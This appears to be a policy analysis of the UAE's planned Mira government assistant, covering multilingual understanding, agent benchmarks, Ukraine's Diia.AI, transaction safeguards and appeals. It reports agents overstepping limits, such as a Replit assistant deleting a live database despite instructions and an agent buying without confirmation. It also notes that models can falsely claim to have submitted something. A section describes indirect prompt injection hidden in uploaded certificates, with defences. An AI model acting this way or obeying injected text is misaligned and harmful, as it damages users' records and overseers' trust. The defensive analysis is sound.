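At Mira Lab, the trial at GITEX, ICP demonstrates residence permit renewals and MOHRE demonstrates employment contracts, according to Al Bayan's *حكومة الإمارات تطلق «مختبر ميره» في «جيتكس 2026» لاختبار خدمات المستقبل* (2026). Because different authorities handle these services, if Mira misinterprets a request, it sends it to the wrong service and possibly to the wrong authority.

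Her wording suggests that she means her own permit. But her mother's stay ends much sooner, and someone who arranged and paid for a relative's visa might well call it "my visa". If Mira applied the request to her residence permit, it might send her employer a reminder and report that the renewal was under way. Her mother would then overstay from 3 April and be fined 50 dirhams (about $14) a day under rules introduced in 2022.

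Mira could prevent this by asking, "Do you want to renew your own residence permit, which expires on 20 May, your work permit at the shop, or your mother's stay as a visitor, which ends on 2 April?" The names and dates help the user recognize which one she means. If Mira asked only "Which type of visa?", the user would need to know the legal categories.

If the user chose either of her own permits, Mira should explain that her employer normally has to apply, and should offer to send a reminder. It should not file a request that the authority will reject.

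Mira also shouldn't ask for clarification when the records leave only one sensible answer. If a man has his own residence permit, no employer and no visiting relatives, he almost certainly means the residence permit, so Mira can go straight to the approval screen. Unnecessary questions would make Mira slower than the forms it replaces, but it should still ask when the request is unclear, because a question takes ten seconds and a wrong filing could take weeks to undo.

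### Working in the user's language or translating first

Mira could interpret the Malayalam message directly, or translate it into Arabic or English and work from the translation. Translating first is simpler to build because engineers can write and test one set of instructions. It also lets employees who take over a case read the translation, and it suits a model that is much stronger in English than in Malayalam.

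Translating a request can fix one meaning of an ambiguous word before anyone notices the ambiguity. Malayalam, Hindi, Urdu, Bengali and Tagalog all borrow the word "visa". An Arabic translation might use *ta'shira*, which often means permission to enter the country, while Al Bayan uses *tasareeh al-iqama*, "residence permits", for ICP's renewal service. The translation could therefore point Mira towards the visitor service even though the original message did not.

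Research supports using both translation into English and prompts in the original language. *Is Translation All You Need?*, a study by Chaoqun Liu and colleagues first released in 2024, compared the two methods across a range of tasks. Translation often helped models trained mainly on English, but prompts in the original language tended to work better when a task depended on cultural knowledge. Understanding what "visa" means in Ajman requires this kind of local knowledge.

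Mira would probably work best if it interpreted and kept the original message, then created the Arabic request from the selected service and fields. It could use translation as a second check and ask the user a question if the two methods led to different services. Using both methods would take more computing time, so it makes most sense for requests that change a record.

### How well current systems understand these languages

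Leading models now do well on written questions in several of the relevant languages. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of around 90 per cent on professionally translated exam questions in Arabic, Hindi and Bengali. The questions are multiple choice and carefully written, so the scores are a weak guide to how a model handles a hurried message with spelling mistakes.

*MASSIVE-Agents* (2025) tests a task closer to Mira's job. A model gets a short command, such as a request to set an alarm, and has to choose from 55 functions and fill in the details. The test has about 900 commands in each of 52 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam, Bengali and Tagalog. Of the 21 models tested, Amazon's Nova Premier had the highest average, at 34 per cent. Results ranged from 57 per cent in English to 7 per cent in Amharic.

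These scores look alarming partly because a model fails a command if it picks the right function but gets one detail wrong. The test also used household commands rather than government services, and models have improved a lot since. The gap between languages is more useful for judging Mira than the scores are, because the tasks were the same in each language.

Longer tasks show a similar pattern. *MAPS* (2025) translated 805 tasks for AI agents into ten languages, including Arabic and Hindi. The agents generally did worse and were less secure outside English, and the size of the drop depended on the task and on how much of the input was in the other language. *FilBench* (2025) tested models on Philippine languages, including Tagalog, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 72 per cent. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so that figure is also out of date.

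Speech is a bigger problem, especially in Arabic dialects. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The *NADI 2025* competition tested speech recognition on eight Arabic dialects, including Emirati. The best system had an average word error rate of about 36 per cent, but got only about 12 per cent of characters wrong. Dialects have no standard spelling, so some of the words counted as wrong were probably close enough for a language model to understand.

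Proto, a company that sells AI assistants, reports on its undated page *Urdu* that its system had a word error rate of 20.6 per cent in Urdu before it was adapted for a Pakistani central bank project. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 10 per cent of ten-word messages would be transcribed perfectly (0.794¹⁰). Many errors would be harmless, but an error in a date or an ID number would not be. Proto offers recorded voice messages in Urdu but has not yet built live voice calls in any language.

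Results from scripted recordings can also mislead. *WER We Stand* (2025) compared three families of speech recognition models in Urdu and found that different models did best on read-aloud speech and on conversation. A supplier could honestly report a good score that is a poor guide to how well the system would understand a worried father on a noisy street.

Less evidence is available for Malayalam and Bengali. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse Voice Transcribe, a speech recognition model that supports more than 70 languages, including Hindi and Malayalam according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). Support means only that the model accepts the language, so before relying on a model like this, Mira's team would need error rates for Malayalam speakers in the UAE asking about permits and appointments.

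Many residents also mix languages or scripts. An Emirati might use an English word for a document in an Arabic sentence, and a Pakistani might type Urdu in Latin letters. *Mixat* (2024) collected 15 hours of Emirati podcasts containing both Arabic and English, and found that existing speech recognition models performed poorly on the dialect and on switches between the languages. *Script Gap* (2025) tested language models on real health messages in Indian languages and Nepali. On a standard accuracy score out of 100, the models scored 5 to 12 points lower when people wrote in Latin letters. They often interpreted these messages correctly but still put them in the wrong category, a mistake that would send a government request to the wrong service.

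Support for typed requests in Arabic, English and Hindi looks realistic for March. We need much more proof that Mira understands voice requests in dialect and typed requests that mix languages before it files anything based on them.

### Which version is legally binding

Article 7 of the UAE Constitution makes Arabic the official language. Most courts work mainly in Arabic, although courts in the financial free zones of Dubai and Abu Dhabi use English. Users should assume that the Arabic version of a federal form or decision takes precedence unless a law or the responsible authority specifies otherwise.

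MOHRE has issued standard employment contracts in Arabic and English, with a third language for workers who need one. The third languages have included Bengali, Chinese, Dari, Hindi, Malayalam, Nepali, Sinhala, Tamil and Urdu, but not Tagalog, presumably because many Filipinos read English. The translation helps the worker understand the terms, but if the versions differ, a court will normally rely on the Arabic.

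Mira could make such differences more common. Ministry staff can check a standard contract once and use it thousands of times, but a language model might write a new summary for every user. For example, the shop manager could approve a Malayalam summary about her mother's stay while the Arabic form renewed something else. Officials do not appear to have said what legal weight Mira's summaries will have.

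This is another reason why the authority's system, not Mira, should send the final approval message. Each authority has a limited number of actions, such as "renew a residence permit", so human translators could translate these in advance. A user who reads no Arabic could also compare the name and document number in the message with those on her card.

She would have difficulty checking the rules themselves, because the official government website is available only in English and Arabic, according to the UAE Government. Mira should therefore let her save the Arabic form and its translation together and approve them later, after showing them to someone who reads Arabic. Keeping both versions would also help settle any dispute about what she agreed to.

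### Testing each language separately

When a test has more requests in the most common languages, the average score can easily hide an assistant's failure in another language. The figures below are made up to illustrate this.

| Language | Test requests | Handled correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Arabic | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Hindi | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| Bengali | 50 | 30 | 60% |
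| All | 1,000 | 933 | 93% |

A government could accurately report an overall score of 93 per cent even if two in five Bengali requests failed. The people affected may also be the least able to use the English version. Each language therefore needs its own published score, based on a test large enough to be reliable.

Test requests should come from native speakers in the UAE describing a need in their own words. Requests translated from English would be too tidy and would miss local uses of words like "visa". For each language, testers should report separate results for typing in its own script, typing in Latin letters, speech, and mixed-language messages. For Arabic, they should also separate Emirati, Egyptian, Levantine and other dialects, because accuracy with Egyptian speakers is weak evidence of accuracy with Emirati speakers.

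A single score per language is not enough to fix problems, so testers should record whether Mira got each of the words, the service, the names and dates, and the reply right. They should also count wrong filings separately from requests that Mira said it did not understand. Suppose Mira scores 90 per cent in two languages. If it asks for help with the other 10 per cent in one language but files the wrong form in the other, only the first language is ready for public use.

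The team could start collecting this evidence at Mira Lab. Staff there are asking visitors about ease of use, how clear the procedures are, speed and whether the services meet their needs, according to Al Bayan, and could also record which language each visitor used. But people at a technology fair are probably more comfortable with English and new apps than the average resident, so the team should also test Mira at places such as workers' accommodation and typing centres, the small shops where many people pay someone to fill in government forms.

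The government could allow filing in each language only after Mira passes a test in that language, and approve text before speech where Mira understands speech less reliably. Until Mira passes the test in Bengali, for example, it could still answer questions in Bengali and send requests to an employee who speaks it. This would be less impressive than launching in 30 languages at once, but Bengali speakers would be much less likely to get the wrong permit.

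## Carrying out the transaction correctly

Once Mira has interpreted a request and the user has approved it, Mira has to change the right government record, and only once. The UAE Government writes that an agentic assistant can complete "permitted actions", and Al Bayan reports that the August design guide covers exceptional cases and technical faults. Officials have not explained how Mira will do any of this, so most of the evidence comes from AI agents used elsewhere.

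### One step at a time

An AI agent works in a loop. The language model chooses a step, and ordinary software sends the matching request to a government system. The software then passes the reply to the model, which chooses the next step. The loop ends when the task is finished, something goes wrong or the agent reaches a limit. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, the limit was 30 steps.

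Suppose that in March 2027 a citizen asks Mira to renew a passport that expires in November. The loop might begin like this:

1. Mira plans the work, from finding the passport to submitting the application.
2. It calls the passport authority's system and asks for her record, using her Emirates ID number.
3. It reads the reply, which contains a passport number, an expiry date and a status.
4. It checks that the record is hers and that nobody has reported the passport lost.
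5. If everything matches, it continues. If the passport is lost, renewal is the wrong service, so it stops and tells her.

Mira would repeat the last four steps for each item in the plan. The most important check comes after it submits the application. A reply of "request received" only confirms that the authority's system got a message, so Mira should look up the application and confirm that it is in her name and is for a renewal. It should not rely on the model's report, because a language model can write "I have submitted your application" without having sent anything.

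### Who decides whether the user qualifies

The model could read the passport rules and the citizen's record and determine whether she can renew. Alternatively, it could collect the facts and pass them to a fixed rule written in a few lines of ordinary software. The rule would check that she is a citizen and that her passport expires within a year, then return yes or no.

The main argument for letting the model decide is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. In RBC-Ukraine's *Епоха AI-агентів* (2026), Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, argues that agents can understand context and make decisions, unlike older software that follows a rigid script. This is an advantage when, for example, a widow asks which of her late husband's documents she has to deal with. But deciding what the law entitles her to is a separate task from working out what she needs.

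Fixed rules are much better than a model for deciding entitlement. They treat identical applicants alike, and staff can check them easily by testing them on thousands of old cases before launch. A refusal can also include the exact condition the applicant failed, whereas a model's explanation may sound reasonable without giving the real reason for its decision.

Telling a model what not to do is also weak protection. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of agents breaking such limits. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A rule in the passport authority's own system would reject an ineligible application regardless of the output of Mira's model.

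Fixed rules still depend on correct facts. If the model reads an expiry date as 2028 instead of 2027, Mira will turn the citizen away. It should take facts directly from official records where it can, and send unclear documents to an employee. A wrong rule, such as the outdated six-month limit on passport renewals, affects everyone it covers. But staff could correct that rule in one place, while a model's occasional errors are harder to detect.

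Some conditions, such as "exceptional circumstances", need judgement. For these, the model could summarise the case for an official, who would decide. It is unclear whether Mira will leave such decisions to officials, because the UAE Government says the wider programme includes AI systems that "make decisions" but does not specify which ones.

### How small errors add up

A long procedure fails much more often than any one of its steps. The figures below are illustrative and are based on a transaction with eight steps, in which a single error makes the whole transaction fail and errors are independent, so one does not make another more likely.

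| Reliability of each step | All eight steps succeed | Failures per million transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92.3% (0.99⁸) | About 77,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% (0.999⁸) | About 8,000 |
| 99%, plus one retry when a check finds an error; the check finds 90% of errors | 99.1% | About 8,700 |
| 99%, plus one retry; the check finds every error | 99.9% | About 800 |

Even if each of the eight steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, about one transaction in 13 fails. If all 308 million of the government's digital transactions in 2025 had involved eight such steps, a success rate of 99.9 per cent per step would still have produced about 2.5 million failures.

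In the third row, ten of every 1,000 attempts at a step go wrong. The check finds nine of those, and a retry nearly always fixes them, but the tenth goes unnoticed. Further retries would barely help, because Mira only retries when the check finds an error. Failures would stay at around 8,000 per million however often it retried, so a better check would help more than a third or fourth attempt.

In practice, errors are often not independent. If the passport authority's system is down, a retry one second later will probably fail too. If the model gets a rule wrong, it may make the same mistake when it checks its own work. A good check therefore uses a different method from the one that produced the mistake, such as applying a fixed rule or checking the official record again.

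Linked errors can lower the total number of failures. Suppose each of the eight steps works 99 per cent of the time, and the only failures come from an outage that stops all eight at once. Then 10,000 transactions per million fail, instead of the 77,000 that would fail if the errors were independent. However, they all fail together, and retrying immediately does not help. A fault could also affect the same people every time, such as everyone whose name contains a hyphen. The average success rate would look good even though those people could never complete a transaction.

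### What tests of customer-service agents show

Tau-bench is the best-known test of this kind of work. An AI model plays a customer, and the agent has to help while following a written policy. The retail part has 115 tasks, such as returns and changes of address, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which change data, according to *CAST* (2026). In a later version, some requests break the policy and the agent must refuse them, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). The agent passes only if the database is correct at the end, so it fails if it cancels the wrong order, even if the conversation was pleasant.

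Some of the latest results come from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, October 2026), which translated the test into Japanese, repaired faulty tasks and ran 18 models on it. The table shows five of the strongest models. Each score is an average over three attempts at every task.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
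| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3% | 85.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |

GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5 are open models, which is the kind FedAI will host under state control. If Mira runs on a similar model, keeping it inside the country need not make it much less capable. However, GLM-5.2 may have had an advantage, because the researchers also used it to play the customer and to check that the tasks were solvable. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

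The scores also somewhat understate the agents' performance. GLM-5.2 failed 85 of its 834 conversations. Another AI model attributed 43 of those failures to the simulated customer, eight to the test itself and 34 to the agent, or about 4 per cent of all conversations. That is impressive for a general-purpose model with no special training, but in a government service the same rate would mean roughly 40,000 agent mistakes per million requests.

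Older tau-bench scores need more caution. Yano and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and gave no preference, so the agent could only guess which one was in the answer key. The scoring also left out conversations in which a model kept returning nothing or garbled commands. As a result, Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, scored 93.3 per cent on the airline tasks. Its score fell to 28.7 per cent when the researchers counted those conversations as failures.

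### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average score does not show whether an agent will repeat the same task correctly. Two hypothetical agents could both average 90 per cent, one by always failing the same tenth of tasks and always completing the rest, the other by having a 10 per cent chance of failure on each attempt at any task. If eight people make the same request, the first agent serves all eight correctly for 90 per cent of request types, while the second does so only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸).

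The first agent would be much easier to use in government because officials could find the tasks it fails and send those to employees. With the second, every request carries some risk of failure, and a user could follow the same steps as a neighbour who got her permit and get a different result.

Tau-bench's pass^k measure estimates the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds on three out of four attempts, its average is 75 per cent, but its pass^2 is 50 per cent because only three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain two successes. The J-tau scores are averages, so they are a poor guide to how likely each model is to succeed on every attempt.

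Rabanser and colleagues directly studied how consistent agents are, how well they handle faults, and whether they can predict when they are likely to fail. They tested 15 models released over about two years and found that large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. The newest models may have narrowed this gap, but Mira's team should not assume that a more capable model will be more reliable.

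The tests also leave out much of what makes government work difficult. The data is fictional, the customer is software, and a conversation lasts minutes, whereas a residence permit can take days. The original data also makes it easy to find the right person. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* added a second customer to see whether agents would act on a name alone. Some did, usually after opening both customers' accounts. Mira will have the user's Emirates ID number from the sign-in, but it could still make the same mistake with the user's relatives or employees.

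*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that small ambiguities in a policy can also change whether a run counts as a success, and government rules have many such ambiguities. A federal entity would learn more by building its own version of tau-bench from real UAE procedures, with invented applicants, and running each task dozens of times.

### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Ukraine already has a national assistant that completes government services in a chat. Diia.AI opened in September 2025 on the web portal of Diia, the country's digital government platform. At launch, it could complete one service, issuing an income certificate. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, 4,364 people used it on the first day and it produced 425 certificates, 23 per cent of all those ordered that day.

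RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026) reports that more than 200,000 people had used Ukraine's assistant by March 2026, but they had received only a little over 6,000 certificates through it, or about three for every 100 users. Many people probably only wanted information, so this is not a failure rate. Issuing these certificates was still the only service the assistant could complete at that point, though it could explain more than 150. For example, according to the OECD, it can suggest a programme for people whose homes the war has damaged and guide them through uploading photos and applying.

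Ukraine's assistant, Diia.AI, reached the Diia phone app on 14 May 2026 with three more services. According to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), by the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation, two produce certificates of residence, one for adults and one for children, and the third handles traffic fines. Dovhaniuk's *“Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application* reports that for a fine, the assistant shows the amount, the date and the details of the violation, the user pays, and a receipt arrives in the chat. The ministry launched the app version as an open beta, a public trial of unfinished software.

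Many more people used the app than the portal. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026) reports that the ministry counted 3 million app users in the first month. The ministry does not appear to have published how many certificates or payments they completed. The portal assistant probably had 350,000 users, a figure that Glavnoe (2026) gives and that matches a ministry update from June. dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us* reports that the assistant issued more than 350,000 certificates, but this widely quoted figure is probably wrong because it is hard to reconcile with 6,000 certificates in March.

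No error rate is available either. RazomUA's *Million in a Week* (May 2026) points out that the ministry publishes figures on reach and speed, but nothing on mistakes or how to appeal against them. Officials often say that AI closes more than 90 per cent of enquiries, but that figure is for a separate chatbot on Diia's support desk, and an enquiry can be closed without being answered correctly. Users can rate each of Diia.AI's replies on the portal, which will help find confusing answers, but someone who has not noticed that her certificate is wrong might rate the reply highly.

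Diia.AI therefore shows that a national assistant can complete simple services for many people, but it provides much less evidence about accuracy. Its services are also among the safest an assistant could offer. A certificate copies information from a register without changing the register, so staff can replace a bad one, and users pay fines themselves.

Software between the user and the model hides personal data from the model, according to *A global case study from Google* (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, 2026). The model therefore cannot easily corrupt the figures on a certificate, such as someone's income, though it could still order the wrong document.

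Ukraine's pace is the most useful comparison with Mira. Ukraine took eight months to go from one service to four. Starting small made sense because 20 services account for 70 per cent of requests in Diia, according to *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. One of the project's leaders said the hard parts were connections to registers, heavy traffic and security. The UAE plans to open several groups of services at once and finish the rest within ten months, including many that change records. It has more money than Ukraine and is not at war, and models have improved since 2025, but nobody has yet shown that a government can do this so quickly.

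### Duplicate payments

A driver asks Mira to pay a fine of 600 dirhams (about $163). The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation comes back, so Mira cannot tell whether the payment arrived. If it tries again, the driver is charged twice. If it instead tells her the payment failed, she will still see a charge on her bank statement.

The usual safeguard is to give each payment a unique number and have the payment system process each number only once. Mira can then safely retry. The number should be tied to the fine rather than to the message, because an impatient driver might open a new chat and ask again. Before any retry, Mira should also check whether the payment system has already received the money.

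Engineers can test this before launch. Rabanser and colleagues describe a method in which testers run the same tasks twice, once normally and once with deliberate timeouts and error messages, then compare the success rates. For payments, testers should also check the total amount paid, and count a run as a failure if the agent paid twice after a timeout.

### Stale records

Mira can follow every rule and still get the wrong result because a record is out of date. It might send a new identity card to a flat the resident left last year, or refuse a renewal because the labour ministry's record still names her old employer.

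Ukraine has faced this problem. Diia can produce a residence certificate easily only if the register of addresses is up to date, and more than 100,000 people have used an online service to update their entries, according to EGAP's *Over 100,000 Ukrainians have updated their residence data via Diia*. The problem is more urgent for an assistant that takes the address from the register, because someone filling in a form herself would type her current address.

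Showing the user the important facts when she approves the request would catch many outdated addresses, but not changes that happen afterwards. If a father approves his daughter's permit renewal on Sunday night and Mira submits it on Tuesday, his own permit could have ended in between. The authority's system should check the key records again just before it processes the request. If any of them have changed, Mira should stop and explain what changed.

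### Partly completed requests

Citizens can renew a passport and an identity card together. Suppose the authority takes the fee and renews the passport, but then its identity card system fails, leaving the request half finished. The citizen might receive the passport and wait weeks for a card that nobody is printing, while Mira shows "in progress". If the citizen applies again, she could pay for a second passport.

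Mira needs a saved record of every completed step, held outside the conversation, so that it can resume at the identity card step without renewing the passport again. It should also show the citizen the status of each part separately, such as "passport renewed, identity card delayed". If the card cannot be finished, the authority can refund that part of the fee. Engineers call such a refund a compensating action because it makes up for an earlier step that they cannot erase.

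Mira should also do all the checks first and leave anything irreversible until last. For a combined renewal, the authority could confirm that both documents are ready for issue before it cancels either old one. This would make a few requests slower, but a citizen about to fly is much better off with a valid old passport than with a half-finished renewal. A time limit on each step would alert an employee when a request gets stuck, so the citizen would not have to discover the problem.

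### Instructions hidden in uploaded documents

Language models do not reliably distinguish between a document they are supposed to read and an instruction they are supposed to follow. Someone could put instructions in a certificate or an invoice to divert the assistant from its task, perhaps in a form that a person looking at the page would miss. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A worker might upload a dishonest recruiter's contract without knowing that it contains such instructions.

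In the worst case, the assistant would change an application, reveal personal data or approve a document it should have questioned. The worker might notice a request to approve an action she had not asked for, or an unrelated question, such as one about her bank account. She might also notice nothing, particularly if the instruction only affected how the assistant assessed the document.

Ukraine's experience suggests that people will try to manipulate Mira from the first day. According to dev.ua, Oleksandr Borniakov, then the acting digital minister, said that a very large share of the requests to Diia.AI on the portal were attempts to break it and that the team had to add more protection. Those users typed their attacks into the chat, but attacks in uploaded files are harder to block because the government has to accept documents written by strangers.

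Filters that look for suspicious text will catch some attacks, but attackers can keep rewording them. A stronger safeguard is to separate reading from acting. One model reads the certificate and can return only a few fixed fields, such as the holder's name, the university and the date. It has no access to government systems, so an instruction in the certificate can't make it take any action there. Ordinary software then checks that each field has the right form, and the part of Mira that submits applications never receives the original text.

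Limiting permissions to one task would also help here. If the worker approved only an employment contract, a request to change her bank details should fail, whatever caused it. When reading is separated from acting, a model limited to fixed fields may miss a useful note in the margin, but an employee can read those notes when a case needs it. The separation also won't stop an ordinary forgery with a false degree or date, so the labour ministry would still have to confirm important certificates with whoever issued them.

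## Dealing with exceptions, mistakes and appeals

Even if Mira handles 99 per cent of requests correctly, errors in the remaining 1 per cent could cause people to lose money or their right to live in the country. According to Al Bayan, the August design guide calls for a handover to a specialist employee when a case is unusual or a system fails. The employee should receive the full details of the request and the steps already completed, so the user does not have to explain everything again. The user should also get a clear result and be able to question, correct or object to it.

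These are sensible requirements, but Al Bayan's account mentions no time limit for the employee to respond. Officials want Mira to work around the clock, but most government offices close at weekends. Someone whose request fails on Friday night could have to wait until Monday to hear from a person.

### When an employee should take over

Dubai's immigration directorate already separates routine humanitarian cases from ones that need judgement. According to GDRFA Dubai's *Renewal of a residence permit for humanitarian cases*, it automatically renews the residence of a UAE citizen's sponsored grandchild if the family has paid a deposit, nothing blocks the renewal and the required checks succeed. Mira could do much of that work. But under GDRFA Dubai's *Issuance of a residence permit for humanitarian cases*, a committee must consider renewals of another permit, apparently for people who lived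 in the country under a father who has since died. Mira could collect the documents for the committee, but it should not predict the decision.

Mira should also hand over a request when the user asks for a person, or when two official records conflict. It is less clear what Mira should do when an applicant fails a rule. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) reports that the UAE's model keeps humans in control of "consequential decisions", while Dubai Protocol describes the goal as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Neither description makes clear whether software may refuse a residence permit without an official reviewing the case.

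A good rule would be to let software approve applications but require an employee to confirm each serious refusal. If 50 of 1,000 applicants fail the automatic checks, staff would need to read only those 50 files. Wrong approvals matter too, but an authority can often correct them later without putting anyone's job at risk. The main weakness is that a busy employee might confirm every refusal without reading it, so the authority should occasionally give staff a refusal it knows is wrong to see whether they notice.

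### What a good handover record contains

The shop manager in Ajman from the earlier visa example has a residence permit that expires on 20 May. Suppose her employer asks Mira to renew it and the identity authority, ICP, refuses. The employee who takes over the case would need a record like this one.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| The request, in the user's own words | "Please renew our manager's residence permit" |
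| Who asked, and with what authority | The shop's owner, who signed in with UAE Pass and represents her sponsor |
| Steps completed | Mira found the permit, took the fee and submitted the application on 1 May |
| Facts used, and their source | The labour ministry's record shows that her job ended on 12 April |
| Where the request stopped | ICP refused it because she appeared to have no employer |
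| What the user disputes | She still works at the shop, and the owner has attached her latest payslip |
| Deadline | Her permit expires on 20 May |
| Who must act next | A named ICP employee, who should reply by 6 May |

The source of each fact is particularly important because without it, the employee might see only "not employed" and ask the owner to resubmit the application, which would produce the same refusal.

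The record should include the original messages as well as a summary. If Mira misunderstood the request, its summary will probably pass the misunderstanding on to the employee. The record should exclude the user's conversations about other matters.

### A wrongly refused renewal

In this example, the labour ministry closed the manager's file by mistake when a colleague with a similar name left the shop. ICP's rule worked correctly, but it relied on incorrect information.

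The first problem is that she might not hear about the refusal. Her sponsor has to renew the permit, as the UAE Government's *Renewing your residence visa* explains, so the notice might go only to the shop. An employer who was careless or wanted her to leave might not tell her. ICP should tell both of them which condition she failed, which record caused the refusal, the last day she can legally stay and how to object.

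Mira cannot overturn the refusal. According to Legal Wires, the 2021 law on foreigners' entry and residence makes ICP solely responsible for applying the rules, so an ICP official has to reopen the case. The labour ministry also has to correct its record, which the government now treats as the official source of her data. Otherwise, even if ICP approves this renewal, her next one could fail too. The handover should create a task for each authority and stay open until both have finished.

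Meanwhile, residents have a limited grace period, which the UAE Government sets at up to six months after a permit expires or is cancelled, depending on their category. Gulf News' *A look at the provisions as per ICP’s latest updates* gives only 30 days after a cancellation, possibly because it describes an older rule. After the grace period, residents owe a fine of 50 dirhams for each day they overstay.

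If the manager's category gives her 60 days, she can stay until 19 July. If the two authorities take until 18 August to correct the mistake, she could owe 1,500 dirhams (about $408) for 30 days of overstaying. Sending the application back for more information might not help, because Gulf News describes an additional fine when an authority returns an overstayer's application and nobody processes it the same day.

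Her Emirates ID expires along with her permit, and if she renews it more than 30 days late, she can be fined separately for it, at 20 dirhams a day up to 1,000 dirhams. An expired card could also make it harder to use a bank or verify a UAE Pass account. If signing in to Mira required a valid card, she would lose access to Mira just when she needed to object.

ICP could prevent most of this by freezing the fines and the expiry date on the day she objects. A freeze for disputed refusals would be a new policy, but ICP has already suspended fines for a large group. In March 2026 it waived them for people who could not leave because of airspace closures, and when the waiver ended in June, those people automatically got another 30 days, according to EY's *UAE cancels waiver of overstay fines and introduces 30-day grace period* (2026). This suggests that ICP can stop fines without each person having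 to apply.

Some people might object only to gain time. ICP could limit the freeze to one objection per application and charge the fines later if the objection clearly had no basis. Such delays seem a much smaller risk than fining people for a mistake in the government's own records.

### Complaints and courts

The manager's easiest option is to object through Mira, which the design guide promises she can do. But ICP also needs a route that works without Mira, in case the manager cannot sign in or the assistant keeps repeating the same answer. It already has one, the Customer Voice Gateway. Gulf News' *Having problems with your UAE visa application?* lists residence renewals and refunds among the subjects the gateway covers, and people can use it even if a typing centre submitted their application.

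Complaints like hers need a quick response. GDRFA Dubai's *Complaints Handling System Requirements Guide according to ISO 10002* has a separate category for urgent complaints that require immediate action, with citizens' passport renewals as an example. ICP could treat any disputed refusal as urgent when the permit has less than a month left.

A complaint about poor service might get her an apology without changing the decision. To challenge the refusal, she should send ICP a formal grievance asking it to withdraw the decision. She should attach the evidence and keep proof of the date she sent it. The UAE does not appear to have a general ombudsman for federal decisions, so if ICP rejects the grievance, a court is the main outside body that can review the decision.

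Article 41 of the UAE Constitution gives people the right to complain to the authorities, including the courts, about violations of their constitutional rights. Article 102 gives federal courts jurisdiction over administrative disputes between the federal government and individuals. Under the civil procedure rules in force until early 2023, people generally had 60 days from learning of an administrative decision to ask a court to cancel it, and a grievance to the authority could extend that time. A newer law has replaced those rules, so anyone challenging a decision should ask a lawyer which limit applies now.

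Going to court does not normally suspend a decision, so she might also have to ask the judge for a temporary order. Few people would sue over a fine of 1,500 dirhams. Suing makes more sense for someone who could lose her job and have to leave the country, but even a few months could be too long for her to wait. A quick review inside ICP would help many more people than a right to sue.

### What Robodebt shows about repeated mistakes

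Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when a government automates a mistake and makes people prove it wrong. The scheme compared the income welfare recipients reported with their annual tax records. It often spread the annual income evenly across the year, even though many recipients had worked for only part of it.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would spread that income across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. The system would then show her earning money while on benefits and send her a debt notice, and she would have to find old payslips to disprove the debt.

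Some people appealed successfully. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped using the method. In November 2019 it finally conceded, in a court case, that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2020 it announced refunds of A$721 million (about US$470 million) for about 470,000 debts. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million (about US$310 million), subject to court approval.

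Robodebt used a simple calculation instead of an AI model, and it pursued people who had not asked for anything, whereas Mira will mostly carry out requests. But the shop manager would be in a similar position to the Australians it pursued, because the government would have a wrong record and she would have to find the evidence against it.

When someone wins an appeal, the authority should look for everyone else affected by the same mistake. If the labour ministry's software closed the manager's file because it matched names badly, it may have closed hundreds of others. Correcting only the files of people who complain would leave out those who did not understand the notice or gave up.

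### Who is responsible when Mira gets it wrong

The entity that makes an official decision should be responsible to the user for it. ICP refused the manager's renewal, so she should be able to complain to ICP without first finding out whether the labour ministry, Mira's front assistant or a software company caused the fault. The government bodies can then decide among themselves who should pay.

UAE law does not appear to settle whether a refusal issued by ICP's software counts as ICP's decision. The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution Issuing the Executive Regulation of Federal Decree-Law* (2022) contains the detailed residence rules. It dates from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so it was probably not written with AI agents in mind. The government could argue that the refusal is still ICP's decision. An applicant might respond that the law requires an authorised official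 to make the decision, and that none did.

Compensation is harder still to obtain. In many legal systems, an employer is responsible for harm that an employee causes at work. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* points out that this approach requires a human agent or employee who is primarily responsible, and there may not be one when an AI system acts alone. A claimant could avoid the problem by arguing that the authority itself was at fault, for example because it launched software without testing it properly. To prove that, she would need test results and logs that only the authority and its suppliers have.

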